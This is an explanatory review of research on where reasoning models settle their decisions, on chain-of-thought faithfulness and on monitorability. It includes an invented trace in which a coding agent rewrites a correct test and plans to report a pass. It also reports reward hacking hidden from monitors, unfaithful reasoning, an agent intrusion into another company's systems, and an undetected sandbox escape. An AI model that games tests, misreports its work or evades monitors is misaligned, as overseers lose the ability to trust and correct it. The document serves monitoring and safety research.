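# Locating the point of decision in a language model's chain of thought

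## What it means to say a model has decided

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write out a long working before they give an answer or take an action. Researchers call this working the chain of thought, and a single instance of it a reasoning trace. The decision point is the place in a trace where the outcome becomes settled, such as the model refusing a request or an agent deleting a file. Finding it would show how much of the writing contributed to the outcome, and how early someone watching the model could have known the outcome.

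Nothing in the text of a chain of thought marks the point of decision, and its position varies from one trace to the next. Even within the same trace, the position depends on the method used to find it, which explains much of the disagreement between experiments.

### How a trace comes about

Models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, one prompt can lead to many different traces, which can end differently. A prefix is the part of a trace up to a chosen token or sentence.

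Each run passes through a stack of layers. At every token and every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers and later tokens build on. Most of what the activations encode never turns into words. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* explains that transformers, the design behind today's language models, can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a single run. A result from an upper layer can get back to the lower layers only through a token that the model writes, so long reasoning has to go through the text. But a choice that takes few steps can be present in the activations before the model writes any of it.

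Training does little to make a model announce a decision at the moment it becomes settled, because nothing in the procedure rewards that timing. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes it, developers reward the final answer and do not grade the trace directly, so training shapes the trace only through its contribution to a rewarded answer.

To look inside a model, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that predict something from the model's activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) builds one of the simplest kinds, for yes-or-no questions. It takes the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, averages them over all training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", does the same for "no", and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, and a new question is scored by how closely its activations point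 that way. The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked "yes" case scores higher than a randomly picked "no" case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A monitor is a person, model or probe that watches a system for unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists the system's actions, outputs, activations and chain of thought as possible inputs to a monitor. Commonly, the monitor is a second language model that reads only the text of the chain of thought and the actions. Reading activations as well requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has but an outside customer of a closed model does not.

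### Four tests

"Decided" here means that the outcome is settled, and it implies nothing about mental processes. Researchers have four ways to check whether the outcome is settled at a given prefix.

Researchers can read a model's chain of thought and see whether it states the outcome. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave prefixes of the chain of thought to a second language model, which had to name the answer the text had reached or return "N/A". The "N/A" option kept the second model from working out the answer itself.

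In forced answering, researchers cut off the trace after a prefix and make the model answer at once. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence. They appended the marker that ends the reasoning, then the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and an empty box for the model to fill.

They can also let the model carry on from the prefix many times over and count how the continuations end, which is resampling. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, fixed a trace through sentence *k*, drew 50 fresh continuations and computed

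share(*k*) = continuations from sentence *k* that end in the outcome ÷ all continuations from sentence *k*.

When nearly all of them reach the same outcome, it counts as settled. How near to all is the researcher's choice.

Finally, they can run a probe on the activations and see whether its score for one outcome passes a threshold.

### An invented example

The trace below and its numbers are invented. A coding agent has a program that fails one of its tests. It can fix the program or edit the test so that the faulty program passes. The test is right, because the year 2000 was a leap year. Forced answering here means stopping the agent and asking which it will do. The agent edits the test after sentence 10.

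| | Invented trace | Probe score for "edit the test" | Continuations that edit the test | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The leap-year test fails: the program gives February 2000 28 days and the test expects 29. | 0.35 | 40% | fix the program |
| 2 | The date function sits in a module that three other programs import. | 0.81 | 76% | fix the program |
| 3 | Any change there means checking all three. | 0.83 | 80% | fix the program |
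| 4 | The test file is short and nothing depends on it. | 0.88 | 94% | fix the program |
| 5 | The expected value is one number on one line. | 0.92 | 94% | edit the test |
| 6 | Let me recall the rule for century years. | 0.90 | 92% | edit the test |
| 7 | Most century years are not leap years, so 28 is defensible. | 0.93 | 96% | edit the test |
| 8 | I will change the expected value in the test to 28. | 0.99 | 98% | edit the test |
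| 9 | That leaves the shared module alone. | 0.99 | 100% | edit the test |
| 10 | After that I will rerun the tests and report that they pass. | 0.99 | 100% | edit the test |

The probe puts the decision at sentence 2 with a threshold of 0.8. Resampling puts it at sentence 4 if the researcher requires more than 90% of continuations to agree on the answer. Forced answering puts it at sentence 5, and reading the text puts it at sentence 8. Sentences 6 and 7 look like deliberation, but they come after the decision by every measure except reading.

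### Why no two tests need agree

The oddest row is sentence 4, where the agent answers "fix the program" if it is stopped and made to answer, but edits the test 94% of the time if it is left to continue. The two results are consistent because the forced answer is based only on the first four sentences, which don't mention changing the test, whereas a continuation can still reach that idea in later sentences.

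Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, put the difference into exact form for mathematics problems. Let π be the probability that the answer is correct if the model stops now, and Φ the probability that it is correct if the model carries on to the end. At the end of the trace the two are equal, because nothing remains to be written. Anywhere earlier,

π − Φ = −(the total change in π still to be expected).

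Two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, yet if stopped now, one would give a correct answer three times in four and the other only one time in four. To separate the chance of answering correctly now from the chance of ending correctly, Zhou and colleagues took 90 places where a small DeepSeek model already had a correct answer and inserted a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right in 32.2% of cases and gave the inserted answer in 64.4%. When allowed to continue, it ended up right in 93.6%, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. Forced answering alone would have recorded a reversal that almost none of the finished traces contain.

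Forcing an answer also adds a question to the text, and the answer can depend on how that question is worded. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, asked for the current answer in two different wordings at the same prefixes. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Many early forced answers are placeholders that the model produces because it has to answer. Accuracy also depends on how the reasoning is stopped. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, waited until four forced answers in a row agreed. The agreed answer was right 39.5% of the time, while closing the reasoning at the same prefix and letting the model write out an answer was right 49.4% of the time. Letting the model continue reasoning was more accurate than either.

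What a probe measures depends on the labels used to train it. A probe trained on how traces ended estimates the same share that resampling counts, but from a single reading of the model's activations. That share limits the probe's accuracy. If 76% of continuations from sentence 2 edit the test, the best possible prediction at that prefix is wrong 24% of the time. Much of the gap between sentence 2 and sentence 4 in the example therefore comes from the thresholds, which are 0.8 for the probe and 90% for resampling. A probe trained on forced answers, like the ones Scalena and colleagues built, estimates forced answers instead.

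A probe may also detect something that merely tends to accompany the outcome, such as the mention of a shared module. The usual check is steering, which means pushing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether behaviour changes. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used this check for decisions to call a tool. A probe can also miss information that is present. When Boppana and colleagues probed one token's activations at a time, their probes scored near chance because no single token reliably carries the answer. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token in the prefix, succeeded on the same task.

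The text can lag far behind the decision. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, a history question, the probe predicts the model's answer with over 90% confidence from the start, but the trace still goes on to "recall" the term. The text can also get ahead of the decision, as when a model writes down a plan and drops it three sentences later.

### What a monitor needs the position for

The plainest reason to locate the decision is that an earlier alarm leaves more time to intervene. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core use of monitors. In the invented trace, an alarm at sentence 8 leaves two sentences before the edit, while an alarm at sentence 4 leaves six. Merrill and Srivastava envisage a gentler intervention, which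 is to catch the commitment as it forms, rewrite that sentence and let the model resume instead of discarding the whole trace. When an agent runs for a long time, the lead can be much larger. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

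The position of the decision also determines which activations are worth reading. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, probed for the decision at four points in the trace. At 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than that of a text-only classifier. At the end it was 0.976. Monitoring activations at the midpoint of those traces would therefore have revealed almost nothing. The high score at the end also calls for caution, because by then the activations may only reflect what the model has just written.

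A human reviewer may have a lot to read, since an agent can produce thousands of traces, and those in Merrill and Srivastava's collection average between 43 and 70 sentences, depending on the model. A reviewer who reads only sentence 8 of the invented trace learns what the agent will do, but needs sentences 2 to 5 to judge whether it was cutting corners or had misunderstood its task, because they show which considerations were in the trace as the outcome shifted.

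The evidence suggests that no fixed position in the trace reliably marks the decision. Measured by forced answering, the decision point in Scalena and colleagues' experiments often fell after only 13 to 23% of the trace in Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and at 43 to 68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For the choice between refusing a request and complying, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that very short prefixes already largely fix the result. A monitor that reads the first token would do well there but fail on the traces in *Why2Speak*. One that waits for the last token has the whole trace, but too late to use most of it. The midpoint suits only traces whose decision falls near it, and an average position of 50% is compatible with half the decisions falling at the start and half at the end. A more basic problem is that the midpoint can't be identified while the model is still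 writing, because the trace's final length is unknown.

Some traces may have no point of decision. Merrill and Srivastava looked for places where the share of deceptive continuations jumped by more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next. In three of their four models, most deceptive traces contained no such jump.

### Finding the point afterwards and catching it live

A researcher can test every prefix of a finished trace. For the invented example, that takes eleven forced answers, including one before the first sentence, or 500 continuations at 50 per sentence. That much computation is acceptable in a study but hard to justify in a running system, where Boppana and colleagues call resampling infeasible. A probe needs only activations that the model has already computed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) makes a similar case against having a second language model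 judge everything an agent does, which it calls slow and prohibitively expensive at scale. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

A finished trace contains information that a live monitor cannot have. Scalena and colleagues define the decision point as the sentence with the largest single rise in the model's confidence, which can be identified only once the trace is over. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can give the correct answer if asked at a given prefix from whether that answer stays correct at every later point. A live monitor can check the first but not the second, which depends on text the model has not yet written.

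A live detector therefore makes a forecast, and it can fire too early or too late. Waiting for a second sentence to confirm the signal reduces false alarms but delays the warning by one sentence. Retrospective measurement is still useful because it supplies the labels for training live probes. Scalena and colleagues trained their probes this way and warn that such probes are prone to inherit the biases of forced answering.

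## What the written reasoning leaves out

A monitor that reads only the chain of thought can locate a decision only if the text reflects it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reports what determined the outcome. They can't check this directly, because nobody has an independent record of the cause. Instead, they usually plant a cause in the prompt, establish that it changed the answer, and look for it in the reasoning.

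### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as a purported expert's suggested answer, and the models followed these cues without mentioning them. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models by inserting six types of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By Young's account, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

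Young ran a larger version on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each of the 498 questions had four options, and Young picked one of the three wrong ones at random as the target. The model answered each question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to the target. The hint counted as having changed the answer only if the second answer differed from the first and matched the target. For example, if a model answers B on its own and the hint points to D, only a switch to D counts. If the model had already chosen D without the hint, the case is excluded, even if the hint would have made D more likely.

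This rule can count accidental switches as influence. Almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer when the choice is close, and a model that switches from the correct answer to a random wrong one will pick the hinted answer a third of the time. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so the data can't separate these accidents from real influence. An accident will usually look as if the model omitted the hint's influence from its reasoning, although there was none to report.

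The hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each of these traces relied on the hint to reach its answer. It found that 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

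### What counts as disclosure

Young also scored the same traces with a second method, in which a keyword search accepted any trace that mentioned the hint and a panel of three language models judged the rest. Its results differ most from the first method's when the hint is an expert's opinion.

| What the hint tells the model | Answers changed | Disclosed, Claude judge | Disclosed, keywords and panel |
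|---|---|---|---|
| It chose the target in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours the target | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list the target as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects the target | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every trace that followed the professor's opinion mentioned the professor, but the Claude judge found that only about half relied on that opinion. The rest presumably mentioned it and then argued for the answer on other grounds. Whether such a mention counts as disclosure depends on how the trace is used. It can prompt a human reviewer to check whether the professor's opinion influenced the answer, but a reader who accepts the stated argument gets the wrong explanation.

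The scoring method changes which hint appears to be disclosed least often. It may also explain part of the gap between the disclosure rates reported for DeepSeek-R1, which were 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that the gap is likely due to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so it is a mistake to quote 25% or 39% as a general property of reasoning models.

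Models mention the hint mostly in their reasoning and often omit it from the final answer. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed the hint. The keywords appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most extreme case, with keywords in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its 819 answers. Young's first paper describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one option and the models gave short answers. In either case, someone who reads only the answers misses more than half of the cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

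*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. A hint might, for example, lead a model to examine option D first and find an argument for it that produces the answer. The trace would then report the argument accurately and omit only the reason for starting with D. The paper also points out that a trace may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint had no effect on the reasoning.

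Whether a hint is helpful or harmful also seems to matter. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is somewhat reassuring for safety monitoring, but less so for anyone who wants to know how the model reached a correct answer.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

Few real prompts contain a leaked answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it often argued that "south of" means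 little between continents and incorrectly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each argument looks passable by itself, but the model could not have produced both by following a single rule of reasoning.

Arcuschin and colleagues collected 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten answers to each question from 15 models. They flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards yes or no across similar questions, and that lean had to favour the wrong answer on the question it got wrong more often. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The last figure represents two pairs, so few that leftover ambiguity in the questions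 could explain them.

These percentages are much lower than Young's, partly because the denominators differ. Young counts omissions only among answers that a hint changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count over all pairs, including the many on which the model had no bias to leave out. Young's omissions come to about 10% of all runs with a written hint. The remaining difference is plausible because Young's hints were designed to mislead.

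A rival explanation is that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the answer then follows honestly from those facts. This remains possible for about half of the flagged pairs in a typical model, where only the facts were inconsistent. It can't explain another 18%, where the facts stayed the same and the argument changed. Arcuschin and colleagues also used probes to show that the model's activations partly encode its lean towards yes or no before the reasoning begins. In those cases, part of what settles the answer is already present before the first sentence and is missing from the written reasoning.

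The same paper reports gaps in mathematical reasoning on problems from the Putnam competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, was asked to find every exponent for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for exponent 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out all exponents from 2 upwards. The final answer was correct, but the trace did not justify it. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a fresh conversation, it classified it as invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting a bad output than for certifying a good one.

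### When the task cannot be done without the text

Following a hint takes almost no computation, since the model only has to copy a letter. Hint experiments therefore examine written reasoning on tasks where the model needs it least. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning is informative when the model can't do the task without it. If a harmful plan needs more sequential steps than a transformer can perform without writing, some of the planning has to appear in the text.

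*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) builds on this idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The one in the *Roadmap* requires a readable record of whatever the model used the text to work out, and tests showing that the model can't do the dangerous parts of a task without writing out its reasoning. It can still hold if the chain of thought isn't completely faithful, or if some reasoning on harmless tasks is hidden. It fails if the model writes no reasoning or writes it in a form that nobody can decode.

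*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning on hard tasks it has solved, and whether that text contains all the reasoning needed for the output. The method doesn't test whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, or look for text written to manipulate the score. It is meant to give early warning that written reasoning is becoming unreadable or disappearing.

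A chain of thought can leave out a good deal and still contain enough for a monitor to detect a problem. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

However, the argument from necessity is weaker for decisions than for plans. The coding agent in the invented example may need to write out its reasoning to understand how the date function behaves, but choosing to edit the test takes hardly any reasoning. A long task can force a model to write a long trace without forcing it to state its choice, so a monitor may learn in full how the agent did something but very little about why.

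### How the evidence changed during 2026

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, called monitoring a model's written reasoning promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile. Longer reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could make the text drift from readable language. Rewarding the reasoning directly could make it look better without making it more accurate. Even rewarding final answers that look good could affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

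Google has since measured the effect of direct pressure on the reasoning text. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that applied this pressure and was not part of any production model. The run concerned reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

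A model's written reasoning may misrepresent its decisions even when training does not target the reasoning directly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) compares two copies of the same base model, one trained with a reward that matched the task and the other with a misspecified reward, which favoured something else. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the misspecified reward was given only for exceeding it. All three models tested with this reward learned to exceed the limit every time, sometimes threefold, while their reasoning mainly discussed how to stay within it.

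Across three tasks, the copies trained with a misspecified reward hacked in 87% of their outputs, against 5% for the copies trained with a well-specified one. A monitor that saw the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. Yan and Hewitt also multiplied the share of traces it flagged from the first group by the share it left unflagged from the second. The result averaged 0.17, while flagging traces at random by coin toss would give 0.25. The monitor never saw the outputs, where a simple word count would have exposed the overlong answers, so these figures describe the content of the reasoning and not the limits of monitoring as a whole. They still count against the argument from necessity, because training had made the hack a habit that the model didn't need to work out in writing, and the written reasoning discussed the prompt instead.

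Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. Taylor and colleagues reported on December 2, 2026 that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models AISI had tested before. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and competition mathematics is an imperfect stand-in for planning a harmful action. But any safety case that relies on tasks being too long to do without written reasoning now needs a higher threshold.

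In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, linked better reasoning without writing to lower perplexity after initial training, which means the model predicts text better. Some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) collects further evidence and notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. This loosens the limit on sequential steps that the argument from necessity relies on. If that is right, the loss of monitorability is a side effect of making models better, and developers can't avoid it just by being careful with rewards.

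Researchers also measure how well a model can control its reasoning text when told to, for example by leaving out specified content. In March 2026, OpenAI found this ability surprisingly low and called that good news. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with further training and with longer reasoning. The November study, however, found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase control. AISI's December tests found that recent models control their reasoning better than earlier ones, according to 凤凰网科技, but struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions and did not report how often they control their reasoning in ordinary use. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more control than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

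Wang and colleagues rightly call a model's abilities to reason silently and to control what it writes imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when it has room. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent. A monitor that can't read the text can miss dangerous actions. When AISI had a monitor watch only actions, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model had its safeguards off and refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

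Some of the decline may be reversible. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer from training samples what the reward favoured, and put that description into the prompts during training. The models began to discuss the reward in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had first been made harder to monitor. It needs no monitor during training, so it puts no pressure on the model to evade one. But reasoning that predicts the output well can still misstate what caused it, so this improvement wouldn't necessarily raise the scores in a hint experiment.

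### One verdict for a whole trace

None of these tests locates the decision. Young's judges return a single yes or no per trace, so a model that credits the professor in its first sentence scores the same as one that does so in its last, even though the first would give a live monitor far more warning. Position can also distort the verdict, because Young's three-model panel was given only 4,000 characters of reasoning to save space. That is roughly a thousand tokens, while the median trace from OLMo-3-7B-Think is 3,818 tokens long. The test with reversed questions is even coarser, because it needs twenty answers to reach one verdict and can't identify which sentence in any of them went wrong.

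Knowing whether a trace is faithful also doesn't tell us where the decision was made. A trace might open by adopting the professor's answer and then spend forty sentences defending it. It would be faithful about the hint, but almost all of it would be post-decision text, meaning reasoning written after the decision point. Another trace might work towards its answer until the last line and still be unfaithful, because it never mentions the hint that determined the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) also distinguishes whether reasoning is faithful from whether it comes after the conclusion, and uses forced answering after each sentence to find out which parts came after.

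## Stopping the reasoning after each sentence and asking for the answer

Lanham and colleagues introduced forced answering in 2023 in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they called it early answering. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. They forced an answer before the first sentence of each chain and again after every sentence. If the answer after a given sentence matches the answer after the full chain, the later sentences did not change it.

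For each task, they plotted how often the model's early answer matched its final one against the share of the reasoning it had been given, and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if the answers always match, even when the model is given no reasoning. It was 0.02 for ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, and 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

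How often reasoning changed the answer was only weakly related to how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test from Chinese civil service exams, reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point, yet the area was the second largest at 0.26. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model could more often reach the same answer without the reasoning text.

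These chains averaged four sentences, which is too short to reveal much about where a model settles on an answer. Today's reasoning models can write thousands of tokens on a hard problem. In June 2026, Scalena and colleagues applied the method to these longer traces to look for a single point where the model commits to its answer.

### From forced answers to a commitment boundary

The experiments used three models with downloadable weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The problems came from the benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science questions).

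Each model first wrote a complete trace, which the researchers split into sentences. Prefix *i* is the question followed by the first *i* sentences, so prefix 0 contains no reasoning. The researchers then forced an answer from each prefix by adding the end-of-reasoning marker and an empty answer box. The box is useful because the marker alone may not stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted only the marker and found that QwQ-32B kept reasoning until it wrote a second marker in 23% or 34% of cases, depending on how they chose the stopping point. Qwen3-14B did this in under 3% of cases.

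The model then filled the box by taking the most probable token at each step. Software compared the result with the model's answer at the end of the full trace, treating equivalent forms, such as 3/2 and 1.5, as the same. The procedure therefore measures when the model converges on its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Scalena and colleagues also recorded a confidence for each prefix:

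*p*(*i*) = the probability, after prefix *i*, of the first token of the final answer.

Using only the answer's first token takes little compute but can mislead. If the final answer is 49 and its first token is "4", a model about to answer 420 will seem confident in 49. The paper excludes traces with such collisions, which were about 9% of the total but 57% of Gemma's 90 traces on AIME 2025, so its result there is based on much less data than the others.

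Each prefix then falls into one of three stages. It is a *final guess* if the forced answer matches the answer at the end of the trace. It is a *passing guess* (the paper calls it a mid-guess) if the model gives a different answer and the confidence clears a threshold. Otherwise it is *no guess*, which covers both missing answers and answers that look like noise. The threshold lies part of the way between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence with all of it:

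τ = *p*(0) + α × (*p*(*n*) − *p*(0)),

where *n* is the number of sentences. If confidence goes from 0.10 to 0.90 over the trace and α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.50. A higher α turns more passing guesses into noise, although on ZebraLogic passing guesses remained the majority even at 0.7. They also go with longer traces. The median gpt-oss-20b trace on MATH-500 had 252 tokens when it contained no passing guess and 893 when it contained at least four, counted without the threshold.

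The commitment boundary, the sentence with the largest single rise, is the *i* with the highest value of *p*(*i*) − *p*(*i* − 1). Two invented traces show how this works:

| Sentences given | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, sudden trace | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Confidence, gradual trace | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

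The boundary falls at sentence 4 in both traces. In the sudden trace, that sentence raises confidence by 0.69, nearly eight times the next-largest rise. In the gradual trace, it raises confidence by 0.14 and the next-largest rise is 0.13, so calling sentence 4 the moment of commitment would be arbitrary. The definition gives every trace a boundary, even when no sentence stands out from the rest.

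A boundary can therefore be evidence of a sharp commitment only if the largest rise is much larger than the others. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was 4.6 times the second largest in the median trace. That ratio is much closer to the sudden trace's than to the gradual one's, but it is a median for one model on one benchmark, and half of the traces had a lower ratio.

Across the four benchmarks, the position ranges from 13 to 23% of the way through the trace for Gemma and from 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Because these ranges don't overlap, Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. Boppana and colleagues read activations instead, and found that whether an answer is known early does depend on difficulty.

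The wording of the trace is little help in finding the boundary. Sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were about as common after it as before it. For Qwen3-14B, roughly 12% of sentences began with "but" both before and after the boundary. A reader who takes these words to mean the answer is still open would often be wrong by this measure.

### Damaging the numbers on either side

If the boundary separates reasoning that shapes the answer from reasoning that merely follows it, damage before the boundary should change the answer more often than damage after it. Scalena and colleagues tested this by altering numbers in the trace, using a technique from *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Small random changes leave a sentence readable but make its arithmetic wrong. At a corruption level of 20%, the model kept its original answer 61% of the time when the damage came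 before the boundary and 95% when it came after.

The 34-point gap is large, but the two conditions differ in more than the location of the damage. When the researchers damaged the text before the boundary, the model had to answer from that damaged prefix alone. When they damaged the text after the boundary, the model still had the whole undamaged prefix, including the sentence that had raised confidence the most. The 95% therefore shows that an intact prefix is enough to produce the answer, even when errors follow it. The later text might also be able to produce the answer, so we can't conclude from this result that it has no effect.

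The missing condition is a damaged prefix followed by an intact tail. If the model then recovered its original answer, the tail would be capable of correcting earlier errors, which is what checking a calculation is for. Zhao and colleagues build this comparison into their own score. For each step, they measure how much damaging it changes the model's confidence in its final answer, once with all earlier steps intact and once with all earlier steps damaged. The score is the average size of the two effects:

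score = ½ × (|effect with intact context| + |effect with damaged context|).

A correct check at the end of a calculation may have no effect unless the calculation is damaged, in which case the effect may be large. The tail test in Scalena's study would miss this effect.

By this fuller measure, many steps still have almost no effect. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B and more than 30% of those written by Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less. These idle steps are mixed in with steps that matter rather than grouped at the end of the trace, and later steps score higher on average than earlier ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea of a causal prefix followed by an idle tail.

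The two findings are easier to reconcile if models tend to copy answers from the text. Later steps are more likely to state the answer, so altering their numbers can change what the model copies. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) isolated this effect by removing only the line that states the answer from worked solutions to arithmetic problems. Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points when that line was present and by 4 points when it was removed.

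Garcia also paired correct working with a wrong answer line. Models of about 7 billion parameters then got almost nothing right. Larger models followed the wrong line less often, 30% of the time at 14 billion parameters (Phi-4) and 1% at 32 billion (Qwen 2.5). Scalena's three models are within or close to this size range, and they were trained to reason at length, so it is uncertain how often they would follow a wrong line.

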